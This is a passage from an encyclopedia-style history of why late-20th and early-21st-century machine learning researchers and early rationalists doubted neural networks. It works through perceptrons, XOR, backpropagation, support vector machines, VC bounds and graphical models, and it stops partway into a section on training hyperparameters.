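# Skepticism about Neural Networks in Late-2000s Machine Learning and among Early Rationalists

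## Neural networks and their rivals before 2005

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve with data instead of following rules a programmer wrote out in full. Neural networks are among its oldest methods and, since 2012, its most successful. For about a decade before 2012, most researchers preferred other methods, chiefly support vector machines and probabilistic graphical models, and only a small minority kept working on neural networks. Outside universities, the American artificial intelligence (AI) writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the bloggers and commenters around him, who became known as rationalists, also wrote dismissively of neural networks in those years.

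### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A training procedure usually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes one of the simplest possible neural networks. Two inputs, each either 0 or 1, feed one output unit. Both connections have a weight of 1, and the unit switches on (outputs 1) only if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The unit therefore computes the logical function AND. The inputs (1, 1) add up to 2, so the unit switches on. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 1, and (0, 0) to 0, so it stays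 off.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began work in 1957 on a machine that could find such weights for itself, which he called the perceptron. Its learning rule raises the weights on active inputs when the output unit stays off but should be on, and lowers them when the unit comes on but should be off. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any setting of the weights gets all the examples right, the rule will reach one after a finite number of corrections. The Mark I perceptron, built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate "association" units and 8 output units. The connections between the sensors and the association units were fixed, so the machine had only a single layer that learned.

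A single layer cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit with weights *a* and *b* switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold *t*. The unit must stay off for (0, 0), so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, which means the unit also switches on for (1, 1), when it should stay off. Training cannot fix this, because no suitable weights exist. Geometrically, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and a single unit can only divide them with one straight line. No straight line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other.

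Adding a unit between input and output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit computes AND, as above, and feeds the output unit through a weight of −2. The direct connections from the inputs keep their weights of 1, and the output's threshold drops to 0.5. The input (1, 0) then gives a sum of 1, so the output comes on, while (1, 1) gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. Researchers knew this by the early 1960s, but they had no rule like Rosenblatt's for learning the weights of hidden units.

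### The dispute of the 1960s

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron, announced it at a press conference in July 1958. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only had to distinguish squares on the left of its field from squares on the right, which it did in 97 out of 100 trials. Olazaran explains that the perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on the grid of sensors, so it could not tell that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. Rosenblatt repeatedly acknowledged this limitation in print.

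His main opponents were Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even, if each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the grid. (With two points, the odd-or-even problem is XOR.) Ordinary computer programs do both easily. Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with several learning layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

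David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, defended the perceptron by replying that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots either, and that Minsky and Papert had treated a provisional step as the finished design. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had led a separate network project, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's book defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything. But by 1969 few people were left to make this case. Widrow had moved on to antennas and signal filters. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics after funding for its network machine ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued without the large grants that the Defense Department's research agency was giving to symbolic AI, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

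Olazaran argues from this that the controversy was settled by a social process, and that the winners' technical superiority was a result of the settlement rather than its cause. This seems too strong for the theorems, since the algebra of XOR doesn't depend on what researchers agree on. It fits the step from one layer to many much better. The critics' intuition about multilayer networks was as unproven as their opponents' hope, but the field came to treat the intuition as something the book had proved. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

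### Backpropagation and the boom of the late 1980s

The missing training rule, backpropagation, reached a wide audience in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article on it in *Nature*. Others had arrived at the method independently. Hinton, a British researcher trained in psychology and AI, soon moved to the University of Toronto and became the leading figure in neural network research.

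Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the error, so that all the weights can shift slightly in the direction that reduces it. A small change in a threshold unit's weight either does nothing or flips the output completely, so networks trained this way use units with a smooth S-shaped curve instead. If the XOR network uses these units and its output for the inputs (1, 1) is too high, the hidden unit should be more active, because it feeds the output through a weight of −2. Raising its activity by 0.1 would lower the output's sum by 0.2. Since both inputs are on, both weights leading into the hidden unit should increase. The general method applies the same reasoning using calculus. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and by the slopes of the curves. One backward pass gives the correction for every weight, even in a deep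 network, which has several layers between input and output.

Backpropagation lacked Rosenblatt's guarantee. Training can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the result even though a better setting exists elsewhere. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, a physicists' analysis from the late 1990s, cited this as one reason to look for an alternative.

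One of the first showpieces was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to turn written English into speech sounds. It was a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories (here, a letter in its surroundings to a sound). NETtalk reached 95 per cent accuracy on its training data, the text it was trained on, and 78 per cent on test data, a further passage from the same speaker, according to Olazaran. Researchers care about the test figure because a program could score perfectly on the training data by memorising it. Performance on new examples is called generalization. A network with many weights and few training examples is prone to overfitting, which means that it fits accidents of the training data that do not recur, and so does worse on new examples than a simpler model would.

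DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, still did better than NETtalk. NETtalk impressed people because it had taken only a summer's work, while DECtalk had taken years. Interest in neural networks grew very fast. Olazaran cites a publication survey that put the research community at 200 people in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. A meeting in 1985 drew 60 participants, and the first big international conference, held in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500. An official at the Defense Department's research agency called the technology more important than the atom bomb, and his study proposed spending $390 million on it over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

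By December 1990 some 300 vendors worldwide were selling neural network products, though Olazaran judged the trade to be in its early stages. Johnson, in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S*, wrote of artificial brains that would balance a chequebook or spot flaws in aircraft engines. According to a history quoted in Work's *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), nearly everyone in computer research had heard of neural nets by then. Minsky's views had changed little. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) he granted that networks did well at recognising patterns, but wrote that they "show few signs of becoming 'smart'". He was almost as critical of symbolic AI, which he thought still lacked common sense, and he wanted systems that combined the two.

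The most solid practical success came from AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where a research group trained networks to read handwritten digits, using images from the US Postal Service. Law reports in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* that the group's 1988 system got 6 per cent of digits wrong, while the group estimated that a human reader would get 2.5 per cent wrong. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, joined that year and applied backpropagation to a design that became the convolutional network, a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position. Yoshua Bengio, later a professor in Montreal, worked with him there as a postdoctoral researcher. From 1996 the group's digit reader went into commercial cheque-processing machines.

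### The rival methods

Neural networks' most successful competitor, the support vector machine, came out of the same laboratory. Isabelle Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* (2016) that Vladimir Vapnik, a mathematician who had developed a statistical theory of learning in the Soviet Union, was a colleague of LeCun and Bengio there. Guyon, who had compared networks with older similarity-based methods in Paris in 1989, dates the invention of the support vector machine to 1991, when she, Vapnik and Bernhard Boser combined one of Vapnik's algorithms with the kernel trick.

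A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that looks for the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. If several lines separate spam from ordinary mail, it picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side, because a new message slightly unlike the old ones will then probably still fall on the correct side. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples, lets a method that draws straight boundaries draw curved ones. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. IEEE's *Support vector machines* names this as the main contrast with neural networks. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings should get the same answer, which may well not happen with a neural network.

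Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed boosting in the 1990s. It trains a series of crude classifiers, each of which concentrates on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) groups boosting with SVMs and with random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, as the typical products of a period in which machine learning became mathematically rigorous.

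Graphical models, which had a different ancestry, are probability distributions drawn as graphs whose links show which variables depend directly on which. A small medical model might link influenza to fever and to cough, but not fever to cough. This assumes that once a doctor knows whether the patient has influenza, knowing about the fever doesn't help predict the cough. Judea Pearl's 1988 book made one family of these models, Bayesian networks, central to AI. Despite the similar name, a Bayesian network is not a neural network, and its nodes stand for things like fever. A user can follow such a model's reasoning from evidence to conclusion, whereas the weights of a neural network, as Haigh notes, correspond to no particular piece of knowledge.

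### The loss of interest after 1995

Historians have studied the end of the first wave of neural network research far more closely than the end of the second. The clearest evidence on the second comes from a quantitative study, *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which tracked the topics of machine learning papers from 1987 to 2018. It found that interest in neural networks fell from about the mid-1990s, as SVMs became popular as a more efficient alternative. This timing does not establish that SVMs caused the decline, since researchers may have tired of networks for other reasons and taken up whatever was newest.

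Other fields changed over later. In language processing research, the first paper to use an SVM appeared in 2000. By 2004 the SVM was the most influential algorithm in that literature, according to *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026), which measures influence by how papers mention algorithms together. Undergraduate teaching moved toward neural networks for a while. Haigh, who studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers networks as a recent arrival there, and students a year behind him encountered them in the standard AI course. The two accounts are compatible if machine learning specialists were losing interest just as the rest of computer science was catching up. Haigh too concludes that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, despite the attention they received in the mid-1990s.

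There were also practical reasons for the change. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that SVMs and graphical models often do better than neural networks on small data sets, while networks gain more from large data sets and fast computers. A researcher in 2000 with a few thousand labelled examples and one desktop machine could compare the methods quite fairly and find that the network did worse. That result was little guide to how the methods would compare with a thousand times the data, which few people at the time could try.

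### The early rationalists

Yudkowsky had no university training and belonged to no machine learning group. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit concerned with machines more intelligent than people. He came to believe that such a machine would be disastrous unless its makers understood very precisely what it would try to do. He first argued about this on SL4, a mailing list he ran. From 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning launched by the economist Robin Hanson, and for a long stretch he posted there almost every day. In 2009 many of its readers moved with him to LessWrong, a site where anyone could publish posts and vote on other people's. The early rationalists are the people who wrote or commented in these three places up to about 2010.

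The early rationalists were few and had almost no influence on machine learning research. Their opinion of neural networks matters because they were among the first people to think at length about the dangers of powerful AI, and the systems that later made those dangers a public concern were neural networks. The academics were mostly choosing a tool for classifying documents, images or genes, while the rationalists were asking how someone might build a mind and whether it could be trusted. Both groups doubted neural networks in the same years, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

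## The case for support vector machines and probabilistic models

The researchers who turned away from neural networks in the 1990s had good reasons, the best being that the alternatives offered mathematical assurances that neural networks lacked. A computer could solve the SVM's training problem exactly, and Vapnik's theory gave reason to expect the solution to work on new data. Graphical models attached a probability to every conclusion.

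### The widest margin

Each training example is a list of numbers *x* with a label *y* of +1 or −1 (for spam or ordinary mail, say). A linear classifier answers +1 where *w*·*x* + *b* is positive and −1 where it is negative. Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w*·*x* is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The points where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0 form a straight boundary between the two classes. Rosenblatt's perceptron and the linear support vector machine both classify this way, but they choose the boundary differently. Rosenblatt's training rule stops at the first boundary that gets every example right, while training a support vector machine finds the best one.

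The distance from a point *x* to the boundary is |*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Multiplying *w* and *b* by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest examples on either side give exactly +1 and −1. Those examples then lie 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, and the empty strip between the classes, called the margin, is 2/‖*w*‖ wide. The widest strip goes with the shortest *w*, which gives the training problem:

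minimise ½‖*w*‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example *i*.

Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces this version to work by Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the Soviet Union in 1963. It has an obvious weakness. A single mislabelled message can make a clean separation impossible, or squeeze the strip to almost nothing. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik dealt with this at Bell Labs in 1995 by letting each example fall short of its target by an amount ξᵢ, at a price *C* per unit:

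minimise ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σξᵢ subject to *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

An example with ξᵢ = 0.5 is inside the strip but on the correct side of the boundary, and one with ξᵢ above 1 is on the wrong side. Allowing such examples is called a soft margin. The user sets *C*, and a small value allows some errors in exchange for a wider strip.

Lagrange's method, the standard way to handle side conditions of this sort, attaches a multiplier αᵢ to each example. At the solution the derivatives with respect to *w* and *b* are zero, so *w* = Σαᵢ*y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and Σαᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0. Substituting these back removes *w*, *b* and the ξᵢ, and leaves what mathematicians call the dual problem:

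maximise Σαᵢ − ½ΣΣαᵢαⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ *C* and Σαᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0.

Most of the multipliers are usually zero. Only examples on the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side can have a positive αᵢ, and these are the support vectors. Suppose an SVM trained on 10,000 messages has 500 of them. Deleting any of the other 9,500 would not move the boundary. So if we train on all but one message and test on that one, the SVM can misclassify it only if it was a support vector. Repeating this for every message gives an error rate of at most 5 per cent, however many measurements describe each message. On average that rate is a fair estimate of the error on new mail, and neural networks had no comparable guarantee.

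### The kernel, and XOR again

The examples appear in the dual problem only through their inner products, which a kernel function can replace. By Guyon's account, Vapnik first proposed to get curved boundaries by adding products of the measurements as extra inputs. The number of products soon becomes unmanageable. An image of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 measurements, about 80,000 products of two pixels, and some 89 billion products of up to five. Guyon suggested a shortcut from the "potential function" method, which Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had developed in the 1960s. Vapnik resisted because those three had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

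The shortcut replaces *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ with a kernel *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) that equals the inner product of the two extended lists, without anyone having to write the lists out. With two inputs, the kernel (*x*·*z* + 1)² is the inner product of lists with six entries:

(1, √2*x*₁, √2*x*₂, *x*₁², *x*₂², √2*x*₁*x*₂).

For the 400-pixel image, computing (*x*·*z* + 1)⁵ takes 400 multiplications, some additions and a fifth power, and it covers all 89 billion products. *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines* (Meila, 2023) includes the Gaussian kernel among the usual choices. This kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list of products. The paper also includes a "neural network" kernel, which uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the units of a network.

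XOR is a good test because no straight line can separate its two classes. With inputs written as −1 and +1, the four points are (±1, ±1), and the label is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The kernel (*x*·*z* + 1)² of a point with itself is (2 + 1)² = 9. For any two different points it is 1, because the inner product is 0 for neighbouring corners and −2 for opposite corners.

The quantity to maximise is therefore

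Σαᵢ − ½[9Σαᵢ² + the sum of αᵢαⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*].

Split the 9 into 8 + 1. The part with the 1 combines with the sum over pairs to make (Σαᵢ*y*ᵢ)², which is zero by the side condition. What remains is Σ(αᵢ − 4αᵢ²). Each term now involves a single multiplier and reaches its peak where 1 − 8αᵢ = 0, so every αᵢ is 1/8. Two labels are positive and two negative, so equal multipliers satisfy the side condition, and all four points are support vectors. (*C* must be at least 1/8 for this solution to be allowed.)

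For a new point (*u*, *v*) the decision function is Σαᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*, or

⅛[(*u* − *v* + 1)² + (−*u* + *v* + 1)² − (*u* + *v* + 1)² − (−*u* − *v* + 1)²] + *b*.

The two positive squares add up to 2(*u* − *v*)² + 2 and the two negative ones to 2(*u* + *v*)² + 2. Their difference is −8*uv*, which the factor of 1/8 reduces to −*uv*. The function must equal 1 at (1, −1), so *b* = 0. The decision function is therefore −*uv*, which is positive exactly when the inputs differ. The SVM has given weight only to the product of the inputs, the one entry of the six in the extended list that matters. Backpropagation may fail on XOR from an unlucky start, but a correct solver for the dual problem gets 1/8 every time.

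SVMs also did well on real data. In a talk at the end of 2007, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun listed results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel misclassified 1.40 per cent of the digits, while ordinary neural networks with two and three layers misclassified 1.60 and 1.53 per cent. Convolutional networks, whose design builds in some knowledge of images, did better than both, as did a network first trained without labels. But a researcher who wanted a general-purpose classifier could reasonably choose the SVM based on these figures.

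### Convexity and local minima

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The SVM's training objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and if an SVM performs badly, the fault lies in the data, the kernel or the value of *C*. Convexity was also useful to theorists. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) wrote that much of the analysis of SVMs is best done by focusing on convexity and setting aside the details of any particular way of scoring errors.

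Even the smallest network with a hidden unit has an error surface that is not bowl-shaped. LeCun's example in the 2007 talk has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and must learn to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If we simplify by having each unit pass on its weighted input unchanged, the output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*, and any two weights whose product is 1 give zero error, including (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Halfway between those two settings, at (0, 0), the output is always 0 and the error is large. A bowl cannot have higher ground between two lowest points. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero, so training that starts there never changes the weights.

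This example has no bad local minimum, but other networks do. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that finding weights to fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless many other problems that seem intractable can also be solved quickly.

LeCun responded by accusing the field's main conference of an epidemic of "convexivitis". He granted that training is unreliable when a network is just large enough for its task, and recommended making the network much larger than necessary and restraining its weights. He argued that many of the minima are then equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. Some are exact copies, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in the small example. LeCun based this argument on his experience training many large networks and had no theorem for it. A sceptic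 in 2007 could fairly reply that others might not get the same results, because LeCun was unusually good at training them.

Part of the theory came seven years later, in 2014, when Yann Dauphin, Bengio and colleagues argued from the statistics of random surfaces that bad local minima should be rare in large networks. Where the slope is zero, the error surface curves up or down in each direction, and a local minimum has to curve up in all of them. If each direction were a coin toss, such a point in a network with 1,000 weights would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being a minimum. Upward curves become more likely near the bottom of the surface, so minima should cluster at low error, and most of the flat points higher up should be saddles, which curve down in at least one direction. Anna Choromanska, LeCun and others reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by treating a network as a spin glass, a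 physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Their derivation assumed that different paths through the network behave independently, which is not true of real networks. In their experiments, though, training from different random starts gave more similar results as the networks grew.

Theorists have also proved results for simplified cases, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues survey in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). One of the oldest they cite is from 1989, when Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed that a two-layer network whose units simply output the weighted sum of their inputs has saddles but no bad local minima. Another result concerns networks so wide that each weight barely has to change during training. The output is then very nearly a linear function of the weights, so training with squared error becomes a convex problem.

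These results show that non-convexity by itself was a weak reason to expect failure, although none of them covers the networks in everyday use. The complaint was correct about the worst case, but researchers had little evidence about how often it would occur in large networks, because few of them trained any.

### Capacity bounds and two dinner bets

Vapnik's main objection concerned generalization. If a family of classifiers can fit any labels on the training examples, a good fit is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3. Lines can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but for any four points there is some labelling they cannot produce, such as XOR on the corners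 of a square. For linear classifiers with *d* inputs, the VC dimension is *d* + 1.

One version of the resulting theorem runs as follows. With *n* training examples and a VC dimension of *h*, there is a 95 per cent chance that the error on new data exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln 80) / *n*].

With 60,000 examples and *h* = 10, this bound is about 4 percentage points, which is useful. With *h* = 10,000, it is 76 points, which guarantees nothing meaningful because random guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time. For networks of threshold units, the VC dimension grows slightly faster than the number of weights, so the bound gave no useful guarantee for a network with tens of thousands of weights, and adding more weights made it worse.

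An SVM with a Gaussian kernel uses infinitely many features, so counting features would suggest that it generalizes badly. The argument for SVMs relied instead on the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If all the data lie within a distance *R* of the centre, the capacity of boundaries with a margin of at least γ is at most about *R*²/γ², whatever the number of features. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said that Vapnik "really believes in his bounds" and worried that neural networks had no equally good way to control capacity. LeCun thought capacity control mattered less than whether a method could compute complicated functions efficiently.

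Vapnik and LeCun had neighbouring offices at Bell Labs, and their camps got on well enough to write together. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a joint abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik, Cortes and others, classed neural networks and SVMs together as gradient-based learning algorithms. Larry Jackel, who ran the department, favoured neural networks. On 14 March 1995 he and Vapnik wrote down two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as a witness.

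Jackel bet that by 14 March 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks working on large databases are "not so bad". The paper defined understanding as having clear conditions and bounds, but Vapnik would still win the dinner if he was the one who worked them out. Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 no one in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

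Jackel lost the bet on theory, and Vapnik lost the one on use. According to LeCun's biography in Piatetsky's interview, the Bell Labs cheque reader was still reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States in the early 2000s. LeCun told Piatetsky that many of the successes after 2010 came from plain backpropagation in networks "not very different" from those of the late 1980s and early 1990s, only much larger and trained on far more data.

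A partial answer to the capacity complaint existed before either deadline. In a 1996 paper on how the size of a network's weights affects generalization, Peter Bartlett, later one of the three who stressed the convexity of SVMs, proved that a network with many small weights can have a low effective capacity, for much the same reason that an SVM with a wide margin can. Such bounds were still too large to be useful for realistic networks, which is why they didn't help Jackel, but they refuted the argument that more weights must mean worse generalization. There was also a precedent in Vapnik's own work. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that he and Chervonenkis had proved an early guarantee for the perceptron by a stability argument, based on how much the result depends on any one example, and seem to have dropped that approach by the 1970s in favour of the VC dimension.

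In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights learned the random labels perfectly, but got only 10 per cent of new pictures right, the same as chance. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, also fitted its training data perfectly, and got about 86 per cent of new pictures right. So a network flexible enough to memorise random labels can still generalise well when there is a real pattern to learn. No bound that depends only on the network's flexibility can explain this, since the flexibility is the same in both cases. The experiment also counts against the complaint about local minima, because training reached zero error even on random labels.

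Researchers dispute how much of Vapnik's theory this refutes. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2018 that kernel machines can also fit noise exactly and still generalize, so the puzzle is not specific to neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older statistical tools explain such results quite well, provided they measure how simple the chosen solution is rather than how many solutions the network could have represented. Simon and colleagues partly disagree. They write that neural networks train and generalize better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain, and they want a theory modelled on physics that predicts average behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees.

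One idea in the survey by Simon and colleagues bears directly on Zhang's experiment. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for deep networks with linear units and found that such networks learn the strongest correlations in the data first. Networks with ordinary units also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If real patterns are mostly strong and accidental ones mostly weak, training would find the real patterns first and memorise only what is left over. Simon and colleagues hypothesize that this helps networks generalize. Work they cite from 2025 derives exactly how training proceeds and how error falls as the data grow, but only for two-layer networks whose units square their input. Jackel would probably still not win his dinner bet, 26 years after the deadline, although theorists have made considerable progress.

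### Neal's infinite network

An elegant argument against neural networks came from Radford Neal, one of Hinton's students. In Toronto in the early 1990s, Neal studied networks trained by Bayesian methods. These methods start with a probability distribution over all possible weights and use the data to shift probability toward the weights that fit, rather than settling on a single set. Neal asked what happens to a network with one hidden layer as the number of hidden units, *H*, goes to infinity.

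Before training, the weights are random, so the output for a given input is the sum of *H* independent random contributions. If the output weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*H*, the spread of this sum stays stable as *H* grows, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve. The outputs for any finite set of inputs likewise approach a joint bell curve, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that statisticians had long used for smoothing data. A Gaussian process can be described without weights or units, using only an average (here zero) and a kernel, which specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs vary together.

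Predictions from a Gaussian process require only linear algebra, so the method has no local minima. It also gives a variance that measures the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose the kernel of every point with itself is 1, and there is one noiseless training example with the value 5. At a new point whose kernel with the example is 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 × 5 = 4, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Far away, where the kernel is 0.1, the prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 0.99, close to the variance of 1 with no data. The user doesn't have to choose a number of hidden units, since there are infinitely many.

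David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist who had done much to develop Bayesian neural networks, asked in lectures in 1997 why anyone should bother with a neural network if the ideal one is a Gaussian process. He was uneasy about this conclusion, because neural networks were supposed to discover features in data, while a Gaussian process only smooths between examples. He wondered whether the field had discarded something valuable. Another drawback was computation time, since the exact calculation takes on the order of *n*³ steps for *n* examples, which is a billion for 1,000 examples and a billion billion for a million.

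MacKay was right to be uneasy. Neal had noticed that as a network becomes infinitely wide, each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible, so no unit represents a particular feature of the data. Neal had studied these networks only in their random starting state, but two decades later theorists began to train them. As Simon and colleagues recount, the first attempts kept the 1/√*H* scaling and produced a network that behaves exactly like a kernel machine. Each weight changes by a negligible amount during training. Together these changes have a large effect on the output, but the hidden units still respond to each input as they did before. Theorists call this regime "lazy". Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

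The lazy regime resulted from the scaling. If the final weights shrink in proportion to 1/*H*, the rest of the network has to change more to compensate, and the hidden units learn features even at infinite width. Scaling can have the same effect in a small network. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 hidden units is trained to imitate one with three. When a multiplier on the output is small, the weights of the 200 units grow and gather around the three directions that matter. The error still falls when the multiplier is large, but the weights barely move.

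Theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on some problems, such as those where the right answer depends on a single combination of 1,000 inputs. A standard kernel measures similarity across all 1,000, while a network can adjust its weights to focus on that combination. Neal's theorem was correct, but it described networks that do not learn features, so the Gaussian process was a replacement only for those. The kernel view is still useful, because Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust a finished language model for a new purpose, takes place close to the lazy regime.

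### The argument for graphical models

An SVM determines only which side of the boundary an example falls on. Kanade's lecture notes *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Methods* (2016) say that the model has no natural probabilistic interpretation, and Bartlett and his co-authors acknowledged the same limitation. This is a serious limitation for a doctor, who can use a graphical model to calculate probabilities. In the model of influenza, fever and cough, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have influenza. Of those, 90 per cent have a fever and 80 per cent a cough, compared with 10 and 20 per cent of everyone else. Then 36 patients have influenza with both symptoms, and 19 have both symptoms without influenza, so a patient with fever and cough has influenza with a probability of 36/55, or about 65 per cent. For a patient with a fever who has not been asked about a cough, the probability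 is 32 per cent. When the model's assumptions hold, these probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 65 in 100 patients given a figure of 65 per cent have the disease.

Anyone can also inspect the assumptions. A colleague who thinks that colds cause both symptoms can add a cold to the graph and see how the answer changes. Scaruffi names a medical diagnosis project at Stanford in 1991 and NASA's Vista project in 1992 among the first applications. Experts built the early graphs mostly by hand. In an interview on *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell's podcast about the field's history, LeCun recalled how learning came into it. Michael Jordan, then a neural network researcher, recommended inviting specialists in Bayesian networks to the annual workshop that Jackel ran at Snowbird. Mitchell, himself a textbook author, remembered speakers of the period taking care to call their Bayesian methods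 "principled". The word was a dig at people who just adjusted weights until the error went down, but it also meant that modellers should be able to say what they had assumed and how sure they were of the result.

Neural networks have only partly caught up on this point. Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern deep networks were badly overconfident, more so than a small network of a 1990s design. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on data held back from training, removed most of the overconfidence. There is no equally simple way to make networks interpretable. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, still call deep learning "famously a black-box" method.

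LeCun told Mitchell that it was "completely wrong methodologically" to drop a better-performing method because another has easier theory. His case was strong for reading cheques or recognising objects in photographs, where examples were plentiful and mistakes were easy to spot. But for a hospital that had 500 patient records and needed well-calibrated probabilities, a graphical model was a sensible choice in 2000 and often still is.

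## Why practitioners called neural networks a black art

Practitioners called neural networks a black art because training one took half a dozen decisions for which nobody had a reliable rule, and the people who made them well had often learned how from a colleague. Around 2005, someone with no interest in Vapnik's bounds could get a classifier working more easily with a support vector machine, which came with a short recipe and free software to carry it out.

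### Training a neural network

The user had to choose the number of hidden layers, the number of units in each, the range of the random starting weights, the step size (how far each correction moves the weights) and often momentum, which carries part of the last correction over into the next. To limit overfitting, the user also decided when to stop training and how much weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to apply. Researchers call these settings, which the user fixes before training, hyperparameters. Suppose a program picks the stopping time and the user tries three values of each of the other six. That makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 3,645 training runs with five random starts for each, and users without the computer time for this had to guess.

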